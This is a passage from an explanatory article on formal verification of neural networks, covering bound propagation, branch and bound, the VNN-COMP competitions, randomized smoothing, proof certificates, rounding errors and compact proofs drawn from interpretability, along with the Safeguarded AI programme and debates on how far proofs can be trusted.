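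Developers can prove narrower properties, for instance that a filter stops a model from ever printing a particular password. Such a proof could be useful, but it would not show that the model is harmless.

### Pedestrians and pixels

A rule that is clear to everyone can be hard to state for a network. "Brake if a pedestrian is present" describes a street, but the network receives a grid of numbers from a camera, so a proof about the network needs a precondition on those numbers.

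In *Vehicle* (2025), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's numbers with proofs about the system around it. Their programming language, Vehicle, closes the gap when people know exactly how a system converts measurements into inputs.

Their example is a simulated car that has to stay on a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind. A sensor measures the car's position relative to the centre of the road, with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small network uses the latest two readings to adjust the car's sideways speed. The proof that the car stays on the road has three parts:

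1. Any controller that obeys a certain rule, stated in metres, keeps the car on the road.
2. The rule in metres follows from a rule about the network's inputs and output.
3. The trained network obeys the second rule.

The system converts readings between −4 and 4 metres into inputs between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. In the table, c is the latest reading, p is the previous one and v is the network's output.

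| | In metres | In the network's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition on c and p | Between −3.25 and 3.25 | Between 0.09375 and 0.90625 |
| Postcondition | −1.25 < v + 2c − p < 1.25 | 2.75 < v + 16c − 8p < 5.25 |

The limit of 3.25 metres is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error. An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can check the middle column against the road. Vehicle produces the right-hand column automatically and passes it to a program that looks for violations.

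Correctness is harder to define for a network that processes camera images, because no known formula identifies which grids of numbers show a pedestrian. If one existed, it could replace the network. Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method doesn't easily apply to vision or language, where people lack clear criteria for correctness. Even the proof for the car assumes limits on the wind and the sensor error, so a stronger gust could push the car off the road although the proof is valid.

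### Fetzer's objection

The car's proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round a network's numbers, often heavily. Daggitt and colleagues note that this mismatch can make verification programs unsound, meaning they declare a property proved when it is false.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more general objection in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee that the machine will behave as the algorithm requires. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

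If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of one of the lender's stored weights, for example, the proof about debt would still be correct for the original network, but the lender's computer would be running a different one.

Fetzer's article drew angry replies. A letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, because program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues against the claim that nobody can verify a real program. Verification compares a program with a specification, and every program, including one running on a physical machine, meets a specification that is trivially true.

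Ladkin's argument refutes the claim in its broadest form, but it relies on a specification that every program meets, and such a specification is useless. The letter's reply is more helpful because it allows a conditional guarantee that the network has the property if the hardware does the arithmetic the proof assumes. Engineers can then test the hardware separately. Fetzer was right that a proof can't make anyone certain about a machine, but a proof can still rule out one large class of errors.

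### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what AI systems do in the world, so they propose including a model of the world in the proof. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to allow for uncertainty, including the kind that nobody can express as a probability.
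- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk it should allow.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guarantee might be a proof covering every input or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing power increases. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the dangers.

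They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but it supports proofs less strongly, because engineers estimate a bridge's strength from approximate models and measurements of its materials.

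Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the most serious dangers. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are safe. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person could require simulating the human body, which has roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers could simulate at most about 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likens demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A buyer with a valid proof would still have to confirm that it described the actual machine.

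Proponents reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that AI is rapidly getting better at finding proofs. A world model can also be cautious instead of exact. For example, if a DNA machine made only sequences from an approved list, a short program could check each order without simulating a body. The machine would reject many harmless orders, and its safety would depend on the list.

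This is a good answer for machines whose safe actions people can list in advance. It is less convincing for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because restricting it to a list of approved answers would remove most of its value. Better ways of finding proofs don't solve that problem, because someone still has to write the specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

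ARIA has since stopped selecting a team for the programme's £18 million machine learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One reason, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

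Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann judges in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Until the programme ends in late 2027, it will concentrate on tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and other designs, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS, an American military research programme, set a precedent when its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In September 2026, ARIA opened a call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then try to break.

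Cybersecurity suits formal proof better than most of the original applications, because engineers can state many security properties exactly. But these proofs will be about the programs that AI systems write, not the networks themselves. Ammann expects that as the search for proofs grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her plan includes tools to help people examine both.

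## How formal verification proves a property of a network

Once someone has written a specification, a program called a verifier can try to prove that a network meets it. The verifier may find a proof that covers every input in the specification, find an input that violates the specification (a counterexample), or run out of time. There are usually too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier analyzes whole ranges of them at once.

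### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would produce no output above 1, but it would leave the inputs in between unchecked.

Interval arithmetic covers those inputs by calculating a range for every number in the network. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, and the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 at the same time, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it tracks each neuron's range without tracking that both depend on the same x.

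One remedy is to split the inputs at x = 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. When x is at least 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. The two cases cover every input, and y is at most 1 in both, which proves the claim.

Another remedy is to replace each neuron's range with a straight line. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never more than x, and ReLU(1 − 2x) is never more than 1 − x. Adding the two bounds gives

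y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1,

which proves the claim without any cases. The lines keep track of how each neuron depends on x, so the two x's cancel.

These lines come from a general rule. The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so a line joining two points on it lies above the graph between them. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

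for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper bound for the first neuron is (z + 1)/2, which equals x. This method is called linear relaxation, because the lines allow some outputs that the neuron never gives.

### From two neurons to many layers

Bound propagation applies the same reasoning to a whole network. The verifier calculates bounds for the first layer from the allowed inputs, uses them to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. Computing intervals takes little more work than running the network, but they tend to become looser with every layer. Linear bounds are slower to compute but usually much tighter. To find them, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, replaces each activation with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer, and works backwards until only the inputs remain.

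The choice of the slope α can determine whether a proof succeeds. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is at most 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the upper bound is x, and with α = 1 it is 1 − x, both of which can be as high as 1. With α = ½, the bound is exactly 0.5. A verifier called α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which maximizes a quantity in much the same way that training minimizes a network's error. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers.

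Sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough. The output of

ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

never exceeds 0.5, but the best available lines prove only that it is at most 0.75. To prove that it stays below 0.6, the verifier can split on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, meaning that its weighted sum is zero or less, x is at most 0.5 and both neurons output 0. If it is on, it outputs exactly 2x − 1. The second neuron outputs at least 2x − 1.5, so the difference is at most 0.5.

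Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary:

1. The verifier takes an open case and calculates bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the property in that case, it closes the case.
3. If they don't, it picks a neuron that could still be on or off and opens a new case for each possibility.
4. It stops when no open cases remain, which proves the property, or when it finds a counterexample.

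Given exact arithmetic and unlimited time, this procedure can settle any question about a ReLU network if the question can be written as linear inequalities. Once a case fixes every neuron as on or off, the network computes only weighted sums, and the standard technique of linear programming can find their exact maximum. Verifiers can also split the range of an input, for example at x = 0.5, which works well for networks with few inputs.

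### When the number of cases explodes

Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty neurons allow more than a billion combinations of on and off. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The actual number of cases is usually much smaller. For many neurons, the bounds show that the weighted sum is always positive or always negative over the allowed inputs, so the verifier doesn't need to split them. Many combinations are also impossible. The two neurons in the first example can't both be on, which rules out one of their four combinations. More generally, a layer of n neurons that all read a single input divides that input's range into at most n + 1 pieces. And if a verifier settles a case without splitting it further, it doesn't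 have to check the combinations within that case separately.

Nobody expects such savings on every network. In the *Reluplex* paper, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can violate a property made of linear inequalities. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

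The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver chooses whether each of the variables A, B, C and so on is true or false, so that every statement in a set, such as "A or B or not C", is true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The fire alarm's one-neuron network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), computes "or" for two inputs, and subtracting a third input inside the ReLU extends it to three. "Not C" is 1 − C. If a network adds up the outputs for m statements, the total reaches m only when all of them are true.

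Inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, must be excluded. The two-neuron network from the start of this section can exclude them, because for x between 0 and 1 its output reaches 1 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly answered every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case. If the usual belief is right, no verifier can be fast on every network. But the proof relies on networks built to encode puzzles, so it doesn't show how hard it is to verify a network trained to sort photographs.

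Experiments show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, even when the network encodes a puzzle. The 2025 competition grouped related problems into benchmarks, and three verifiers solved every problem in a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables each. A program called ReluSplitter can make verification harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more undecided neurons. On the benchmark that included these rewritten networks, the best verifier solved only 77.7% of the problems. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on what they are. Developers can train networks to be easy to verify, though often with the loss of accuracy that Dolcetti and colleagues describe.

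### The verification competition

The competition has been held every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Teams choose from computers of equal cost, and the time limits for a whole benchmark generally cannot exceed six hours in total. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for failing to answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a guess raises a verifier's expected score only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

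Often nobody knows beforehand whether a network has the property being checked. When two verifiers disagree, the competition organisers take the counterexample from the one that reported a violation and run the network on it. A claimed proof therefore counts as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven verifiers in 2025. On the main track's 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,493 of the 2,699 problems and found counterexamples in 1,082, with no recorded errors. The 124 problems it left unsolved were all about classifying images.

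The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks from the main and extended tracks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, pictures in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
| Generating pictures of a road | 0.5–68 million | 100% |
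| VGGNet16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 100% |

Verifiers have become much better at solving the ACAS Xu problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but its benchmark had only 18 problems, and some of them allowed a change to just one pixel, which is too small to switch most neurons on or off. The networks that generate pictures have millions of parameters but only five inputs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems allow changes to the whole picture. Their designers removed the problems that a basic linear method could already prove, so the percentages for these two benchmarks understate how often verifiers would succeed on ordinary pictures.

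Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the most recent contest, whose results the organisers presented in July 2026. It had 13 verifiers and 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network was again VGGNet16, and α,β-CROWN won again.

A new verifier called Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written by AI with little line-by-line human review. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck's success suggests that AI can help people build verifiers faster, but it also makes it more important to check a verifier's answers without trusting its code.

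### Transformers and language models

The largest language models are much larger than these networks. Kimi K2, an openly available model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table.

Transformers are also harder to bound than other networks of the same size. Their attention modules multiply activations by one another, so fixing each ReLU as on or off doesn't reduce the network to weighted sums. Linear bounds on a product can be very loose. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the product is 0. A verifier can tighten these bounds by splitting the ranges of a and b, but a large model contains an enormous number of such products.

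The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision transformers and simplified them to make verification possible. It gave them two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts of an attention module that work in parallel), and replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to bound. The resulting networks sort pictures into ten categories and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The specification was local robustness with ε = 1/255, one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The team left out pictures for which a simple search found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 problems, and no verifier found a counterexample for any of the other 75.

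The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to chatbots. One of its networks recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises certain medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. To write a specification, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The network must give the correct label to every point in the box.

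In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems in this benchmark, 647 of them by finding a counterexample. Each counterexample is a point in the box, but there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that supplies its input, so a rewording that falls outside the box could still get the wrong label.

These proofs cover tiny transformers, or small networks attached to larger ones. They are still far from a proof about everything a large language model might write. Such a proof would also require a kind of specification that nobody has been able to provide.

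### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee for much larger networks, but the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The method does not need access to the network's weights. To classify a photograph, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

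Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version of the guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network labels a noisy copy "husky" with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "husky" for every photograph within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

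The formula follows from a limit on how much moving the photograph can reduce the share of noisy copies labelled "husky". Moving the photograph moves the whole cloud of copies, and the share falls fastest if the boundary between "husky" and the other labels is a flat surface at right angles to the move. If a share p of the cloud starts on the husky side of such a boundary, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, so more than half of the copies are still on that side after any shorter move. Because the flat boundary is the worst case, more than half also keep the label "husky" with a boundary of any other shape.

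Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. Suppose the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "husky". By the same calculation as for a clean test record, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, then

R = 0.25 × 2.46 ≈ 0.62.

An attacker could therefore change a single pixel value by up to 0.62 without changing the label. If the change were spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values of a full-size photograph in the VGGNet16 benchmark, each value could change by only 0.0016, less than half a step on the brightness scale. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 would raise R only to about 0.95. More noise also increases R for a given p, but it makes the photographs harder to recognise, so p falls and the classifier makes more mistakes.

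The method only runs the network, so each copy takes as much computation as one ordinary decision, whatever the network's size. But each decision still needs thousands of runs, and the estimate of p has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee is a form of local robustness, so it can hold for a wrong label as well as a right one. Text has no pixel values to change slightly, so versions for language typically delete or replace words at random and guarantee that the label stays the same when a limited number of words change.

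### Certificates for a verifier's answer

Anyone can check a counterexample that a verifier finds, but a verifier may report that a property is proved without giving any evidence. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) notes that verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found ones that reported false properties as proved.

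The 2025 competition included a benchmark designed to expose such errors. The designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 problems, so any reported proof should be wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and both received points for these answers in the scoring tables instead of penalties. Kaulen and colleagues say that future contests may use known answers to judge the results. Their longer-term goal is to require a certificate for every proof.

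For a ReLU network, a certificate can be a tree of cases with a short calculation at the end of each branch. The proof that y never exceeds 1.5 in the first example starts by assuming that some input makes y greater than 1.5. If the first neuron is off, y = 1 − 2x, so y + 2x = 1. But x is at least 0, so y + 2x must be greater than 1.5, which is a contradiction. If the first neuron is on, y = 2x − 1, so y − 2x = −1. But x is at most 1, so y − 2x must be greater than −0.5, which is also a contradiction.

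The certificate needs only two multipliers to record each contradiction, 1 for the limit on y and 2 for the limit on x. A checker multiplies, adds and confirms that the result is impossible. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear equations and inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution.

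A checker is also a program and can have errors. The verifier Marabou already produced certificates of this kind, but its original checker was written in C++, used rounded arithmetic and had not been proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a new checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, no input can violate the property. On average, it took between 4.5 and 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking.

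Duong and colleagues took a different approach and designed a certificate format for several verifiers. It lists the cases but leaves out the multipliers, so the checker has to show for itself that each case is impossible, using a program for solving systems of linear constraints. In their small example, a network has four ReLU neurons, and therefore 16 combinations of on and off, but its certificate needs only four cases:

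- Neuron 4 is off.
- Neuron 4 is on and neuron 2 is off.
- Neurons 4, 2 and 1 are on.
- Neurons 4 and 2 are on and neuron 1 is off.

Neuron 3 doesn't appear because the bounds were tight enough without splitting on it.

Tests of the format covered 400 problems about networks with 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters. Certificates from α,β-CROWN averaged 230 cases and those from NeuralSAT averaged 95, though NeuralSAT's cases were harder to check individually. The checker confirmed 93.7% of the proofs from one verifier and 99.4% from the other. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 38 seconds, compared with 785 seconds for Marabou's own checker.

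Certificates can also be shrunk after the search ends, because a verifier records many facts that the proof doesn't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which facts the final contradictions depend on and delete the rest. Their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

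There is probably a limit to how much such methods can shorten certificates. A counterexample is always quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that no format gives every "no" answer to an NP-complete problem a short certificate. If they are right, some true properties of ReLU networks have only enormous certificates. Even a certificate with 230 cases, which a machine can check in seconds, may mean little to a person.

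### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, as the proof about the car did. But computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. Different chips and programs add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

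In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. A verifier called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark under the exact rule, with 190 reported proofs. With the allowance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong, and its score on that benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

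An allowance can let a proof and a counterexample both count as correct, because a property can be true as written but false once the limits are slightly looser. Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026, in which a counterexample refutes a rival's proof only if it breaks the specification exactly, on one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that comes within 0.0001 of breaking it still earns full points.

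Verifiers can guard against their own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the true value between the bounds but makes them slightly looser. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they don't make the same claim for graphics chips, which are faster. The Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic, so its checking has no rounding errors. But the certificate still describes an ideal network that computes without rounding, unlike the one people use.

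TorchLean, a framework from February 2026, works inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. An engineer defines a network once, and TorchLean uses that definition both to run the network and to prove things about it. The definition can include the rounding rules of 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof can account for the numbers a computer would produce. TorchLean also checks certificates based on interval and linear bounds. Its guarantees carry over to a deployed network only if the deployed software follows the same rounding rules and adds numbers in the same order. Software for graphics chips often reorders additions to save time.

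## Proofs short enough for a person to follow

A machine can check a proof that no person could read. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. The proof showed that every map contains at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions, and a computer worked through the list to show that none could occur in the smallest map needing five colours. Appel and Haken later wrote that the result dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to it, partly because the computations made the proof longer than people had traditionally accepted.

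A proof is surveyable if a person can read it through and grasp it as a whole. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes the traditional view that proofs are surveyable, certain and knowable without relying on observation. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in a 1979 essay, reprinted in an anthology (Tymoczko 1986), that the four-colour proof did not fit this view. He saw it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by the results of an experiment, the computer's run. People therefore believe the theorem partly for the kind of reason they believe a laboratory result.

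In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed using more computing in the proof of the four color theorem. He wanted a single run of one program, together with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program answers "yes". Later work went in this direction. According to *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, streamlined versions of the proof, notably one from 1994, led to full acceptance even though they used computers for more of the work. In 2004, Georges Gonthier put the whole proof into a formal verification system. People became more certain of the theorem, although they were no more able to read all the cases in its proof.

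### Why people believe proofs

Lipton had earlier co-written a well-known attack on the formal verification of software. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Someone explains the proof to colleagues, referees look for mistakes, and other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Without this process, a proof does little to establish a theorem. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese mathematicians announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

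Program verifications don't go through this process because they are long and tedious, and nobody wants to hear about them. De Millo and colleagues wrote that verifications "cannot really be read", so people must either take them on faith or not believe them.

The journal printed readers' replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), and many agreed with the article. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote that the most serious errors were in specifications, where a proof could not catch them. Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, disagreed. He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that no election can decide which. He compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on some diagrams. In a later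 comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he wrote that the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification.

The history of the four-colour theorem supports Lamport, since machine checking helped settle a result that people could not check by reading. A partial answer to Abramson's question is that a verifier can produce a certificate that a much smaller program checks. But De Millo and colleagues were right that people learn little from reading such a proof.

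A machine-checked proof guarantees the stated property if the specification and the checker are right. Someone deciding whether to trust a network may need only that guarantee, and then gains little from being able to follow the proof. A human reader is also more likely than a good checker to miss a mistake. But a proof that people can follow also shows them why the property holds. For example, anyone who has read the short proof that more debt never raises an applicant's score knows which changes to the network would invalidate it.

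### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it possible to write shorter proofs about it. A compact proof is much shorter than checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention module with one head, and no ReLU neurons.

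The networks got 99.92% of all possible lists right on average, so the researchers could not prove that the networks never make a mistake. They instead proved lower bounds on accuracy, meaning that a network gets at least a certain share of the lists right.

They studied the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The 20 therefore gets about 92% of the attention in the list 20, 18, 5, 3, but only about 53% in the list 20, 19, 19, 19. The copying step turns attention to 20 into a high score for the answer "20". The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number around the attention module to the output.

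### From trillions of operations to millions

The brute-force proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list 20, 5, 11, 8, each number pushes a wrong answer's score up or down relative to the score for 20, and the network is right if the pushes add up to less than zero for every wrong answer. If the 11 favours a wrong answer more than the 5 does, replacing the 5 with another 11 makes the list harder. If the 11 favours it less, replacing the 11 with another 5 makes the list harder. So if the network gets both 20, 11, 11, 8 and 20, 5, 5, 8 right, it must also get 20, 5, 11, 8 right.

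The researchers therefore need to check only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. For each combination they assume the least favourable order. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, so they call this the cubic proof.

To shorten the proof further, the researchers have to avoid checking every combination of three values. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, they can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. They can also bound parts of the network separately, but this can lose information. Suppose one part of a score is y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another is −y plus a tiny remainder. Their sum is always tiny, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and about −10, gives a lower bound of about −10. The researchers reduce this loss by moving the average of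 the second part into the first before finding the minimums.

They compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter variants. The table shows average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
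| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

To prove that the network is at least 70% accurate, someone who knew nothing about it would have to run it on about 70% of the lists, which would take roughly 100 trillion operations. The sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million. The advantage grows with the length of the list. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

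Each of these proofs consists of a written argument that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any network of this design, and a record of that calculation for one network's weights. A person can follow the argument, but only a computer would work through 2 million operations, so even the shortest of these proofs is only partly surveyable.

The guarantees are also loose. Testing a network on 10,000 random lists would give a much more precise estimate of its accuracy, though not a certain one. Like an average error rate, a guarantee doesn't show which lists a network gets wrong. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview, Filan raised the problem of rare but very bad failures. Gross replied that researchers can give the important cases more weight without changing the proof strategy, but acknowledged that the bounds might then be much worse.

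### How understanding affects a proof

One of the experiment's two main findings is that shorter proofs seem to require, and provide, more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof lacked by counting its unexplained dimensions, which are the separate quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. The parts of a proof that were hard to shorten also seemed to match the parts of the network that nobody understood, such as exactly how it copies numbers.

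Some of this relationship is probably built into the measure, since a proof that goes through fewer combinations has fewer quantities to look up. But the proofs also revealed facts about the networks. For instance, replacing the direct path's output with an average barely changed the bound, which showed that this path varies little with the last number.

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful understanding leads to tighter bounds, even when the proofs are equally long. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on a number's size. Among the 151 networks, those for which this was closer to the truth tended to get higher guarantees. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in guarantees between networks. The evidence comes from a single toy task, and Gross and colleagues call it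 preliminary.

### Structureless noise

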